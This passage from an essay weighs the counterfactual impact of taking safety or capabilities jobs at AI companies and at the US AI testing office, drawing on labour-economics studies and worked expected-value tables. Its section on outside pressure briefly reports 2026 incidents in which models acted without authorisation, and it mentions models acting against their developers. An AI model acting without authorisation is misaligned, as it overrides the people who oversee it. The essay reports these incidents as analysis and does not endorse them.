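*Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2020) combined administrative wage data with surveys and a laboratory labour market. In the wage data, jobs that people regard as immoral paid more. In the laboratory market, the immorality itself raised pay, because many participants wanted extra money before they would do the immoral work. Participants who measured as least averse to acting immorally were the most likely to end up doing that work, and they also had a relative preference for jobs outside the laboratory that people regard as immoral.

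If capabilities roles work in the same way, the next person in line for one will tend to care less than the average researcher, partly because the pay is high. That would strengthen the case for a candidate who does care to take the job. But the mechanism depends on people seeing the work as immoral, and most people who work in AI probably don't. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 10% of the public. It cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which the figures were 56% for experts and 17% for the public. Someone who expects AI to do a great deal of good has no moral reason to avoid a capabilities role, and may take it for idealistic reasons. So the experiment best supports the prediction that, among people who already believe the work is dangerous, those who mind least about contributing to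 the danger will remain candidates.

A field experiment in Zambia found that recruiting ambitious people need not mean hiring people who care less about others. Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and Lee (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, worked with a national recruitment drive for a new kind of community health worker across 48 districts. The recruitment material stressed career prospects in some districts and service to the community in the others. The job was the same everywhere, so any later difference in performance came from who had applied and been chosen. The career message attracted applicants who were on average less prosocial (less motivated to help others), but this difference existed only among the less talented applicants. The top applicants it attracted were more talented than those who responded to the service message and just as prosocial, and they got the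 jobs. Health workers recruited with the career message made 29% more household visits, and the share of underweight children in their areas fell by about 25%.

The Zambian result suggests that the average applicant is a poor guide to who the replacement hire in AI would be. A well-paid safety role at a famous company may attract hundreds of people who mainly want the salary and prestige, but the person who would be hired instead comes from the top of the ranking, where applicants may be both ambitious and concerned about safety. This is more plausible if the employer can recognise good safety work. The analogy is limited because almost everyone agrees about what a good health worker does, whereas a public-spirited applicant for an AI job may not think that AI might cause a catastrophe.

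In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied how much people in rural Uganda expected to earn in a new post as a village health promoter. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants and made the post more likely to be filled. But they also led people to think the job did less good for the community, which discouraged strongly prosocial people from applying. This mattered because the most socially motivated recruits stayed longer and performed better.

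The Ugandan applicants used pay to guess the nature of a new job, and applicants for some AI jobs may do the same. An outsider who sees a new "preparedness" job at several times a civil servant's salary may conclude that it is a commercial job with a public-spirited title, and not apply. Experienced safety researchers already know what such teams do, so they have less need to guess from the pay. High pay is therefore most likely to deter people who care about catastrophic risk when the job is new and the applicants come from outside the field. High pay also makes the job less likely to stay vacant, which in the model reduces both the benefit of taking a safety role and the harm of taking a capabilities role.

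### Alignment teams and wider pools

An alignment team tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. People who apply to one have often chosen the field because they worry about catastrophic risk, and some have spent years preparing for the work. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote in his comment on the letter that he had dedicated his career to making highly capable AI safe. Interviewers also tend to share the concern and can ask applicants about it. For such a team, the 80% chance used in section two that the replacement cares about catastrophic risk may be reasonable. If so, most of the candidate's impact has to come from being better at the work than the replacement, or from what the replacement does instead.

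Jobs in product, lobbying, security and capabilities draw on wider pools of candidates. A product manager could come from any large software company, where success usually means shipping something that customers want. A company hiring a lobbyist wants somebody who can persuade officials to support its positions, and it may reject an applicant who favours strict rules for the company. The person it hires could therefore care less about catastrophic risk than the average applicant. Political screening of appointees can have a similar effect in government posts.

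Computer security specialists can move between banks, cloud providers and AI companies without changing their daily work. Most probably give little thought to AI catastrophe, but they guard a model's files from theft anyway, out of professional habit. An "indifferent" replacement in security could therefore make many of the same choices as the candidate, which would justify an m well above zero.

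The job title affects how likely the next candidate is to care about catastrophic risk, but even wide candidate pools include some people who do. Besides safety researchers, akrolsmir's list includes a recruiter, account executives, network engineers and many people who work on pretraining.

The pool also changes when people who care about catastrophic risk refuse to apply. Suppose 100 people are qualified for the release-testing post, of whom 30 care almost as much as the candidate, 50 are indifferent and 20 cut corners, and the employer chooses without regard to motivation. The candidate's expected advantage is 14.8, as before. If half of the caring people decide that nobody should work for such a company, only 15 of the remaining 85 care, or about 18%, and the candidate's advantage rises to 16.8. If all 30 stay away, it rises to 19.8.

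The candidate's advantage grew only because the expected value of the replacement fell from 11.2 to 6.2. The candidate's own value is still 26, so the larger figure is not good news. When safety-minded people generally refuse these jobs, each one who accepts looks more impressive, but the average hire gets worse. Conversely, if a careers adviser persuades many safety-minded people to apply, each of them will probably displace someone similar, and each one's advantage will shrink even though the company has better staff.

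One person's refusal hardly changes a pool of a hundred candidates. The effect comes from many people following the same rule, and it has to be weighed against the good they do elsewhere and any difficulty the company has filling its posts. Schneider, Brun and Weber's results suggest that the company would respond partly by raising pay, which would attract people less troubled by the work.

### Finding out about one vacancy

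A candidate with an offer can usually make a better estimate than one based on the whole applicant pool, starting with the people who held the post before, especially if there were several. If the last three all came from safety research, the next one probably would too. A single predecessor is weak evidence. If someone left the post after a dispute over safety, the managers may choose a replacement they expect to cause less trouble. The backgrounds of the team's most recent hires are more useful than those of its founders, who may have joined when the company was small and most applicants had a strong interest in its mission.

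The job advertisement affects who applies, as the recruiters in Zambia found. One that asks applicants how they would reduce catastrophic risk will put off some people who have never thought about it. Others will learn to exaggerate their concern, which is easy to do. An advertisement that mentions only growth, speed and pay suggests that the employer is not looking for safety motivation, though a manager who cares about safety may still favour it at interview.

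Todd advised candidates to ask the employer what it would do without them. Only the hiring manager knows the answer, but the manager also wants the candidate to say yes and may resort to flattery, such as "we'd struggle to find anyone like you". Narrow questions are harder to answer that way. The candidate can ask whether there is a second person the manager would be happy to hire and what that person does now, or, if there is no such person, whether the company would reopen the search or leave the post empty. The candidate can also ask what the previous holder did when a test result was unclear, and whether the manager thought it was the right call. The reply may show how the company wants the next hire to behave.

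Candidates can also infer something about the runner-up from their own interviews. If the interviewers spent an hour on catastrophic risk and chose the candidate partly for the answers, the runner-up probably gave good answers too, which is some reason to expect a replacement with similar concern for safety. If nobody raised the subject, the company selected on other grounds, and the runner-up's concern is closer to that of the applicant pool as a whole.

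A candidate can use Bayes' rule to work out how much such evidence should change the estimate. Suppose the candidate starts with the chances of 30% for a caring replacement, 50% for an indifferent one and 20% for a corner-cutter, then learns that the runner-up signed *Pacing the Frontier*. If the candidate guesses that a caring person is twice as likely to sign as either of the others, doubling the 30% gives weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. These add up to 1.3, so the chance of a caring replacement rises to 0.6/1.3, or 46%, and the candidate's expected advantage falls from 14.8 to 12.1.

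Now suppose the candidate learns instead that the runner-up gave up a better-paid job to spend two years on safety research. If 60% of caring people in this pool have done something similar, but only 10% of indifferent people and 5% of corner-cutters, the chances that the runner-up is caring, indifferent or a corner-cutter become 75%, 21% and 4%. The expected advantage falls to 7.0. A past sacrifice like this changes the estimate much more than a signature does, because fewer people would make it without caring.

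### Correcting for a flattering view of oneself

The candidate judges both their own concern about catastrophic risk and the next candidate's, and has an interest in the result. Tappin and McKay (2017), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, asked 270 people to rate themselves and the average person on traits related to morality, sociability and competence in pursuing goals. People know more about themselves than about strangers, so some difference between the ratings could be rational. The researchers estimated how much of the difference this could justify and treated the rest as irrational. Nearly everyone inflated their own moral qualities, and inflated them more than their other qualities.

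A candidate who thinks "I would take the warning seriously, but the next person wouldn't" is making this kind of comparison. The study can't show that the candidate is wrong, because it dealt with general traits such as honesty and compared people with the average person, whereas someone who has worked on AI safety for ten years has real evidence of being unusual. But the candidate knows their own intentions and sees only the other person's CV. It would be fairer to judge both people on what an outsider could verify, such as jobs they turned down or times they held up a project to their own disadvantage. Many candidates would find less evidence of concern for safety in their own record than they expected.

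Suppose the candidate's true motivation is 0.7 instead of 0.8, and that they have underrated every possible replacement by 0.1. These corrections are invented, but they are modest for a scale that runs from −1 to 1. In the high-discretion safety role, they lower the candidate's value by 2.0 and raise the replacement's by 1.9, so the candidate's advantage falls by 3.9 in every case.

| Replacement hire | Advantage before correction | Advantage after correction |
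|---|---|---|
| Cares almost as much | 3.2 | −0.7 |
| Indifferent | 16.5 | 12.6 |
| Cuts corners | 27.9 | 24.0 |
| Wide pool (30%, 50%, 20%) | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Safety-minded pool (80%, 15%, 5%) | 6.4 | 2.5 |

Correcting for candidates' tendency to overrate their own concern for safety hardly matters if the replacement would cut corners. It matters more if the replacement cares almost as much as the candidate claims to, because after the correction the replacement cares slightly more, and the candidate's advantage becomes a disadvantage. In the pool of replacements that suits an alignment team, the correction removes about three-fifths of the candidate's expected advantage. Overrating oneself is therefore most misleading in the jobs where safety-minded people most often compete with each other.

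The correction can also decide a close choice between two jobs. When the replacement was indifferent, taking the post instead of the nonprofit research worth 12 added 4.5. After the correction, it adds only 0.6. This assumes that the nonprofit figure is right, but a candidate who has overrated their own motivation may also have overrated what they would achieve at the nonprofit.

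## How far a job at an AI company lets its holder's values matter

A candidate's safety motivation matters only as far as the job gives them discretion, and the model's figures for discretion were invented. To estimate how much discretion a real job would give them, the candidate needs to know who would set their tasks, who could see how they do them, who could overrule them, and what downsides overruling them would have.

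### Formal and real authority

The release-testing lead has little to decide if the company's policy specifies the tests, the settings and the score at which a release must stop. But if the policy requires only that staff check new models for dangerous abilities, the lead chooses the tests and decides what counts as a pass. The executives read a short report, so if a model failed twice before it passed, they won't know unless someone looks at the logs. They can still reject the lead's recommendation.

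Whether superiors reject an employee's proposal depends largely on what they know. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects whose merits neither knows at first, and each can spend effort to learn them. A superior who learns them picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate learns them, the superior does better to approve his proposal than to pick blindly, so he gets his way without the formal right to decide.

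Let E be the probability that the superior finds out, e the probability that the subordinate does, and α the probability that they prefer the same project. The subordinate has real authority in a share (1 − E)e of decisions. His preferences change the outcome only in the share (1 − E)e(1 − α) where he also prefers a different project from the superior.

Suppose a company's executives closely review 40% of release decisions, the lead understands the model well in 90% of cases, and the lead and executives want the same thing 80% of the time. The lead has real authority over 54% of releases but changes the outcome of only about 11%. An equally able replacement who always wanted what the executives wanted would change none. If the executives could closely review only 10% of decisions, the lead would change about 16%.

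Several conditions give a subordinate more real authority even though the superior keeps the right to decide. A superior with too many people to supervise can't investigate every proposal, and an urgent decision leaves less time to check. When several superiors share the benefit of checking, each may leave it to the others. A superior may also want a reputation for intervening only on important matters, because subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding out what is best. Executives at a frontier AI company are probably overloaded and in a hurry before a launch, which gives their staff more control over details. But a flagship release matters a great deal to the company, so executives are much more likely to examine a recommendation to delay it than a change to the test settings.

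The executives also have more reason to check someone who disagrees with them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior's gain from more investigation is proportional to 1 − αe. If the executives and the lead want the same thing in 40% of cases instead of 80%, that quantity rises from 0.28 to 0.64. So where the executives' aims are closer to the replacement's than to the candidate's, a large difference in motivation between the two tends to reduce the candidate's discretion, and therefore how much that difference matters. If the executives think the lead would ask for a delay whatever the tests found, they may stop deferring to the lead even when they know nothing about the AI model themselves.

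A superior also loses something by overruling a subordinate. Aghion and Tirole describe arrangements in which the subordinate can act without approval and the superior can only reverse the decision later. She reverses it only when she would lose more by letting it stand. If the testing lead can hold a release, and the executives would have to explain to the board why they cancelled the hold, they may accept a delay of a week but not three months. The lead can probably make the hold harder to overrule by putting the objection in writing, since the executives would have to answer for ignoring it if the model later caused harm.

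The candidate's decisions contribute to counterfactual impact only if they aren't overruled. Suppose a company considers releasing ten borderline models in a year, and the replacement would approve them all. The candidate recommends holding four, but the executives overrule three of those recommendations, so the candidate changes the outcome for one model in ten. Nobody would have checked the replacement's approvals, but that doesn't affect the result, because the executives wanted to release the other nine models anyway.

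### Evidence that individuals matter

Economists have measured how much individuals matter in jobs that many people do. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) examines 16 million public purchases in Russia. When buying off-the-shelf goods, procurement officers are meant to pay as little as possible within the rules. The researchers used the text of contracts to group nearly identical purchases. Many officers bought for several organisations, and many organisations used several officers, so the researchers could separate an officer's effect on prices from an organisation's. Together, officers and organisations accounted for 39% of the variation in prices, with each responsible for about half of that share. When an organisation switched to a more effective officer, the prices it paid fell sharply.

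So nearly a fifth of the variation came from the individual officer, in a job with formal rules and a narrow goal. Most of this probably reflects differences in competence. Officers who paid less set lower maximum prices and attracted more bidders, while measures of corruption did little to predict who paid more. But Best and colleagues didn't measure what the officers cared about, and an officer indifferent to public money might also make less effort to find bidders.

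Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, came closer to isolating motivation. They linked US federal personnel records to voter registrations and to more than a million contracts for services and works. When the presidency changed parties, some procurement officers gained a president of their own party and others lost one. Comparing each officer's contracts before and after these changes kept ability roughly constant. When an officer's party was out of power, cost overruns were larger by about 1% of a contract's initial value, an increase of about 6% over the average overrun of 18.6%. The effect was similar in size for Democrats and Republicans.

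Most of the effect came from contracts of $25,000 or more, where it was 1.8% of the contract's value. For smaller contracts it was 0.4%, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Large contracts tend to be more complex and to depend more on the officer's effort and choices, so the pattern fits the model's assumption that motivation matters more when people have more discretion.

However, the study mostly concerns people's effort rather than their aims. Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that politically misaligned officers received harder contracts. In a large survey, federal employees reported more effort and a stronger sense of their organisation's mission when their own party held the White House. In the report's model, this would mean a clash of values lowers competence. A safety-minded candidate who dislikes the company's direction may similarly become less competent,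 which would reduce their advantage over a replacement who is happy with it.

Evidence that people steer organisations in different directions comes mainly from studies of executives, and researchers dispute it. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed slightly over 500 top managers, who had each worked at two or more large US firms for at least three years per firm, to see whether habits such as a taste for acquisitions carried over to the next firm. Adding the managers' identities to a statistical model that already accounted for differences between firms increased the share of variation in company policies it explained by over four percentage points on average. Bertrand and Schoar did not establish whether the differences between managers came from their preferences, skills or opinions.

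They also pointed out that a board may decide to expand and then hire an aggressive manager to carry out the plan. In that case the runner-up would probably have been aggressive too, so the manager's personal style would have little counterfactual impact. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) found some support for this. When a chief executive left for reasons unrelated to the firm's situation, the firm's policies changed no more than usual. Large changes followed other departures, especially when the firm had a deeper pool of successors, which suggests that boards choose a style on purpose. Similarly, if an AI company hires a cautious testing lead because its executives have decided to be cautious, they would probably have hired another cautious person if the first had declined.

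The original result may also be partly spurious. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, tried to replicate it and generally found weaker effects. When they randomly reassigned managers in the data to firms where those managers had never worked, the invented careers explained company policy about as well as the real ones. They accepted that managers might have styles too complex to show up in financial statements. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos theorize that differences between managers matter more in complex settings, where managers allocate their limited attention in ways that amplify small differences in expertise. In simpler settings, they allocate it in ways that dampen those differences. If Dessein and Santos are right, two leads should differ more in how they investigate an unfamiliar model than in how they run a checklist.

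None of these studies compares two equally able people with different values in an ordinary technical job. They give good reason to expect people in the same post to differ in competence, and some reason to expect motivation to affect effort. They give much less support for a large d, so a candidate has to justify one from the details of the job.

### Discretion in different jobs

A release-testing lead has the most discretion before the executives see a result. The lead can choose which dangers to test for, how hard to try to make the model misbehave, and how to describe an ambiguous score. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a subordinate with an unwelcome proposal may be tempted to present it late, when the superior has less time to check it, but that the delay may arouse suspicion. A lead would probably do better to agree with the executives months ahead on what score will delay a launch,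 when they give up nothing by agreeing.

Safety researchers often choose their own topics, and a manager may need a year to find out whether a topic was worthwhile, so a researcher's concern for safety and judgment can both affect the work a lot. But someone else usually decides how much computing power the research gets. 80,000 Hours notes that researchers inside these companies may have stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than they would elsewhere. These advantages help a competent person achieve more, but don't necessarily give them more choice about what to work on. The company's interests can also influence which topics researchers choose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, helped developers control their models but also made the models more useful, and arguably sped up the whole field. A researcher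 who proposes work of that kind will probably get resources more easily than one whose results could only delay a product.

In computer security, being lax is easier than being strict. A neglected weakness may go unnoticed until someone steals files, but a rule that limits access to a model annoys every researcher it slows down, and their complaints soon reach an executive who can relax it. Security staff usually fix obvious weaknesses out of professional habit, so the candidate's values matter mainly for expensive or unpopular precautions.

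Policy jobs differ in how much their holders' values matter. A lobbyist can't publicly support a law that the company opposes, though nobody supervises every private conversation with an official. The person who drafts a company's safety policy may have more influence, because executives and lawyers usually edit a draft instead of starting again. The policy can also affect other companies. 80,000 Hours says that Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", which set out precautions for increasingly capable models, seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar frameworks within a year. No single drafter is responsible for all of that influence, and later managers can rewrite the policy.

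Capabilities engineers often have plenty of freedom over methods but little over goals. Their managers can quickly see whether a change improved the model. Aghion and Tirole's work on pay helps explain why this freedom leaves little room for an engineer's own values. When a subordinate has better incentives, his superior checks his work less, because he has more reason to propose what the superior wants. If the pay is good enough, he always proposes it. An engineer with valuable company shares may therefore work almost unsupervised and still make the same decisions as the chief executive would.

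The engineer's most important choice may be which team to join. 80,000 Hours thinks building larger models with more data and computing power probably speeds up progress toward transformative AI the most, while adapting a finished model for customers does less. But if an engineer moves from the first kind of team to the second, the company will probably fill the vacancy.

Employees in any of these jobs can try to change the company's culture. 80,000 Hours suggests that an employee can act as part of an organisation's conscience, especially in a small company, by raising concerns or even resigning. It warns that this often makes no difference or backfires, and advises against taking a job mainly to influence the culture. In the model, this influence would justify a small addition to d, larger in a team of ten than in a company of several thousand.

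### The number of concerned colleagues

The impact of one more concerned employee also depends on how many the company already has. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagined a company rushing to build powerful AI. Its leaders talk about the risks, but only ten employees take seriously the danger that a model will act against its developers. The ten have little political capital, but staff are fairly free to start projects on their own, and the company finds it easier to leave the ten alone than to fire them as long as they use few resources and stay out of everyone's way. Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood, thought that ten really thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company.

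In the comments he said he usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, although this depends on the person's skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, where he expected many people to try to introduce reasonable safety measures anyway, so one more would add much less. Anthropic might still be a good place to do research that other companies could use.

If each concerned employee has an independent 20% chance of noticing a particular serious problem, the first one raises the chance that somebody notices it from zero to 20%. The tenth adds 2.7 percentage points, and the thirty-first adds 0.025.

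Noticing a problem may not be enough, though. If the executives act only when at least three people raise it, the first employee achieves nothing alone. The tenth adds 6.0 percentage points to the chance that three or more notice the problem, and the thirty-first adds 0.7. Under either assumption, one more person adds little where thirty are already at work. But Shlegeris compared ten people with none, so the comparison doesn't show how much good the first one or two could do.

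Several commenters thought he had overestimated how much the ten could achieve. He sometimes pictured them with 3% of the company's computing power. One critic started from 1%, assuming the company has about a thousand researchers, then lowered the estimate to 0.3% because the company would value the group's work less than other research. Another commenter doubted that a careless company would give so much computing power to a subject it didn't care about. The first critic did not think this disagreement was crucial, since even 0.3% would allow some useful safety work.

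That critic mainly objected that almost any useful change disrupts other people's workflows. The ten would need information from busy colleagues and changes to systems that other teams rely on. Someone replied that the critic was generalising from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. But another commenter agreed with the critic, arguing that people who have just got something working will not risk breaking it without a clear benefit. If the critics are right, the ten have real authority over their own projects but very little over anything that affects the product.

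The critic also doubted that ten safety researchers chosen at random would accomplish much, even if a well-selected group might. One defender of the argument agreed that some of the ten would need drive and political skill that are unusual in AI safety. A technical interview is unlikely to measure that skill. A candidate who cares a lot about safety but can't win over a sceptical product manager may have much less discretion at a careless company than the job description suggests.

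Trying and failing could also do harm. One commenter worried that a company might conclude that people concerned about these risks constantly cause problems, and stop hiring them. A candidate who handled disagreements badly could then make later hires less likely to care about catastrophic risk, even in jobs the candidate never held.

### Careful and careless companies

The replacement hire at a careful company would probably care about safety too, so the candidate's own concern for safety adds little there. The candidate is likely to care much more than the replacement would at a careless company, but the executives may ignore what the candidate recommends.

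For example, the careful company might hire from the earlier safety-minded pool (80% caring, 15% indifferent, 5% corner-cutting), while the corresponding chances at the careless company might be 10%, 50% and 40%. Everything else is the same as in the release-testing example.

| Discretion (d) | Candidate's expected advantage, careful company | Candidate's expected advantage, careless company |
|---|---|---|
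| 20 | 6.4 | 19.7 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

At equal discretion, the candidate adds about three times as much at the careless company. But discretion is unlikely to be equal. If it is 20 at the careful company and 5 at the careless one, the candidate adds 6.4 at the careful company and 5.3 at the careless one. The candidate would add the same amount at both if discretion at the careless company were about 6.2, or 31% of that at the careful one. A candidate whose objections would change one decision in two at the careful company and one in ten at the careless one should therefore prefer the careful company, despite the smaller gap there.

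Having many colleagues who care about safety can reverse this result. If they would have caught three-quarters of the bad decisions anyway, only a quarter of the careful company's 20 units depends on the candidate, and the advantage there falls from 6.4 to 2.0. This calculation illustrates Shlegeris's point about Anthropic.

The earlier correction for a flattering view of oneself also favours the careless company, since it lowers that company's figure only from 5.3 to 4.3, but the other from 6.4 to 2.5. The careless company's figure falls less partly because the job there allows little discretion, which limits the damage from misjudging anyone's values.

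A careless company may also be less determined to fill a safety post. In a post with a discretion of 5, the candidate is worth 14, so a 50% chance that it would otherwise stay empty raises the expected advantage from 5.3 to 9.7. On the other hand, the table leaves out any safety work that the careful company's caring runner-up would do elsewhere, which counts in favour of taking the careful company's job.

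### Outside pressure

Outside pressure can make an indifferent manager behave like a concerned one. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after the incidents of July to September 2026, in which their models acted without authorisation. Concern about catastrophic risk may well have influenced those decisions, but a manager indifferent to that risk would also have had reasons to pause, such as avoiding lawsuits, reassuring customers and preventing an embarrassing second incident. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that the people in charge cared more about catastrophic risk than their likely replacements would have.

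In the model, this kind of pressure raises the replacement's m without changing what he cares about. If scrutiny leads an indifferent person to choose as someone with a motivation of 0.5 would, his value in the high-discretion safety role rises from 9.5 to 19, and the candidate's advantage falls from 16.5 to 7.0. If a corner-cutter's choices improve from −0.6 to 0.3, the candidate's advantage falls from 27.9 to 10.8.

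Pressure can also make executives more willing to listen. At a careless company with a discretion of 5, the candidate's advantage over an indifferent replacement is 4.5. If an incident raises discretion to 20 and the replacement's m to 0.5, the advantage rises to 7.0. The motivation gap shrinks by at least half, but the candidate has much more opportunity to act on the difference.

A manager's values probably affect the details of a pause more than the decision to have one. Someone has to decide which training runs it covers and what the company must learn before they restart. A manager indifferent to safety may want to resume when journalists and officials stop asking questions, whereas a concerned one would first want to know why the models behaved as they did. Outsiders can easily see that a company has stopped but will find it harder to judge whether it has fixed the problem, so the manager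 has more discretion over the restart than over the decision to pause.

The effect on the replacement is likely to fade with the publicity. If scrutiny lasts for three months of a year and the indifferent replacement then returns to his usual habits, the candidate's advantage averages 14.1 over the year, much closer to the ordinary 16.5 than to the 7.0 during the crisis. That average weights every month equally, so it would overstate the candidate's impact if the company made its most dangerous decisions while outsiders were watching.

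## Government agencies and standards bodies

When a company's first choice turns down a safety job, the company usually offers it to the next applicant on its list. In government, a minister may instead appoint someone who never applied, or a president's staff may block a person the agency has already chosen. Either may base the decision on that person's known views or past employer. The replacement hire may therefore closely resemble the original candidate, or may be chosen because they differ from them. On standards committees, where many experts are volunteers, there may be no replacement hire at all.

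### Four appointments at the US testing agency

The main US example is a small office that tests advanced AI models. President Biden's administration set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

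Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute on 16 April 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano had led alignment work at OpenAI and had ties to effective altruism. Before the announcement, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign because they feared those ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. VentureBeat cited at least two anonymous sources but did not report how many people objected. Readers disagreed about how much the story proved, since the objectors could have been two unhappy people or a large part of the staff.

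VentureBeat also reported that Raimondo was said to have made the choice herself. An appointer who wants somebody worried about severe risks will probably look for another such person if the first one declines. The motivation gap between the two is then small, even if most qualified people are indifferent to those risks. But in her public statement, Raimondo praised the new leaders as the best in their fields and did not mention their views on catastrophe.

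Collin Burns joined CAISI in April 2026 after working at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), a digest of a Washington Post report, says that he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration over military use of its models. One added that some senior White House figures had not known about his selection in advance.

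The Commerce Department's public account was blander. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, an official told Mitchell (2026) that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Her sources said it had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. The two accounts could describe the same four days, since new employees usually spend their first week onboarding. They differ mainly on whether the White House or the department made the decision, and the department never publicly cited Anthropic as the reason.

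NIST confirmed Fall's appointment to MeriTalk. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research. He resigned in July, after about three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been meant to be temporary. The department's April statement, as Mitchell quoted it, called Fall the next director and mentioned no time limit. In an August letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna cited reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, and asked the department to explain. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right.

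Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### What a past employer says about safety motivation

None of this establishes that Burns cared more about catastrophic risk than Fall did. People join Anthropic for the research, the salary or the colleagues as well as for its mission. Fall had held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and had led on national security at the White House science office, and someone who has spent years on defence research may take biological weapons very seriously. His published career does not directly show how he would handle a borderline test result.

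The sacrifice Burns made to take the job may be better evidence of his concern about catastrophe than his employer's name. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic shares and moved across the country. Few people would do that for a routine government post. But running the main US office for testing AI is also prestigious, so the sacrifice could reflect ambition or a wish to serve instead.

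The administration reportedly objected to Anthropic, not to the industry. In November 2026, Trump nominated Palantir's security chief to run the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir's LoSapio to head CISA* reports that observers thought the administration wanted someone from a high-profile technology company. A rule against former Anthropic staff could still leave candidates who care less about safety on average, because Anthropic had the highest share of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* among the three companies Trask compared. That effect would be unintended, and the rule wouldn't exclude an equally concerned person from a university.

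A candidate for a political post should find out who can veto the appointment and what they object to. If they object to the candidate's former employer, the replacement could hold any view about catastrophic risk. If they object to the candidate's concern about catastrophic risk, the replacement will probably care less about it than the average qualified person.

### The chance of staying in post

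A candidate who might lose the post early has to reduce the estimate. Let p be the probability that someone removes the candidate almost at once, and V₃ the value of the successor whom the authorities then choose. Leaving aside what everyone would do elsewhere, the counterfactual impact is

(1 − p)(V₁ − V₂) + p(V₃ − V₂)

If the successor is the person who would have had the job anyway, V₃ equals V₂ and the second part is zero, which leaves the usual advantage multiplied by the chance of staying. But the authorities may deliberately choose a successor who differs from the person they removed. The table uses the high-discretion safety role from the earlier model, with an indifferent replacement hire, so the candidate's advantage is 16.5 when removal is impossible.

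| Successor after a removal | 25% chance of removal | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares almost as much as the candidate | 15.7 | 14.9 | 14.1 |
| Indifferent | 12.4 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| Cuts corners | 9.5 | 2.6 | −4.4 |

If a removal would bring in someone who cuts corners, taking the post does net harm once the chance of removal exceeds about 59%. It would then have been better to appoint a less conspicuous candidate, or someone with no known view. This can happen even if the authorities don't want a careless successor, since they may choose someone for loyalty or for distance from a particular company who happens to be careless. Nothing public suggests that Fall was careless, so his appointment illustrates only the first part of the mechanism, in which one choice replaces another.

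The opportunity cost makes an early removal worse. Suppose the candidate gives up the nonprofit research worth 12 and can't return to it. If the candidate is certain to keep the job, taking it adds 4.5. If there is a 50% chance of removal and the successor is indifferent to safety, taking it leads to an expected loss of 3.75. A candidate who can arrange a right to return to the research should do so before accepting the job.

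Turnover among directors of the US office suggests a fairly high p. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 after a year, shortly after the change of president. Burns held the job for four days and Fall for three months. Three months is an eighth of a two-year term, and a new director probably spends much of those three months hiring and learning how the office works.

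Lower-level posts may be more secure. Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, more than two years after the reported revolt and even though a new president had removed "safety" from the office's name. But he is only one case. Fortune reported in February 2025 that most of the institute's staff were still on probation, which typically lasts a year for new federal employees, and that planned layoffs might be fatal to the institute.

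Keeping the job doesn't guarantee discretion either. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Fall holding technical meetings in Washington while the Commerce Secretary, the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff shaped policy. Transformer, whose main funder also supports work on AI safety, concluded that the office's tests had little influence on the outcome. Neither the companies nor other agencies had a legal duty to listen to the office.

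Transformer reported that the administration also stopped the office that month from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) and asked the White House to let the office publish where possible. Khanna's letter cites a joint assessment with the UK's AI Security Institute in July, so the halt wasn't complete at first, but by November the Associated Press reported that publication had stopped. A director who cared a great deal about warning the public would have had little more chance to do so than an indifferent one, although both could still choose what to test and what to tell a company in private.

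The same type of job can have more influence in another country. Transformer reports that the UK institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its US counterpart. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities, and neither credited the US office with any.

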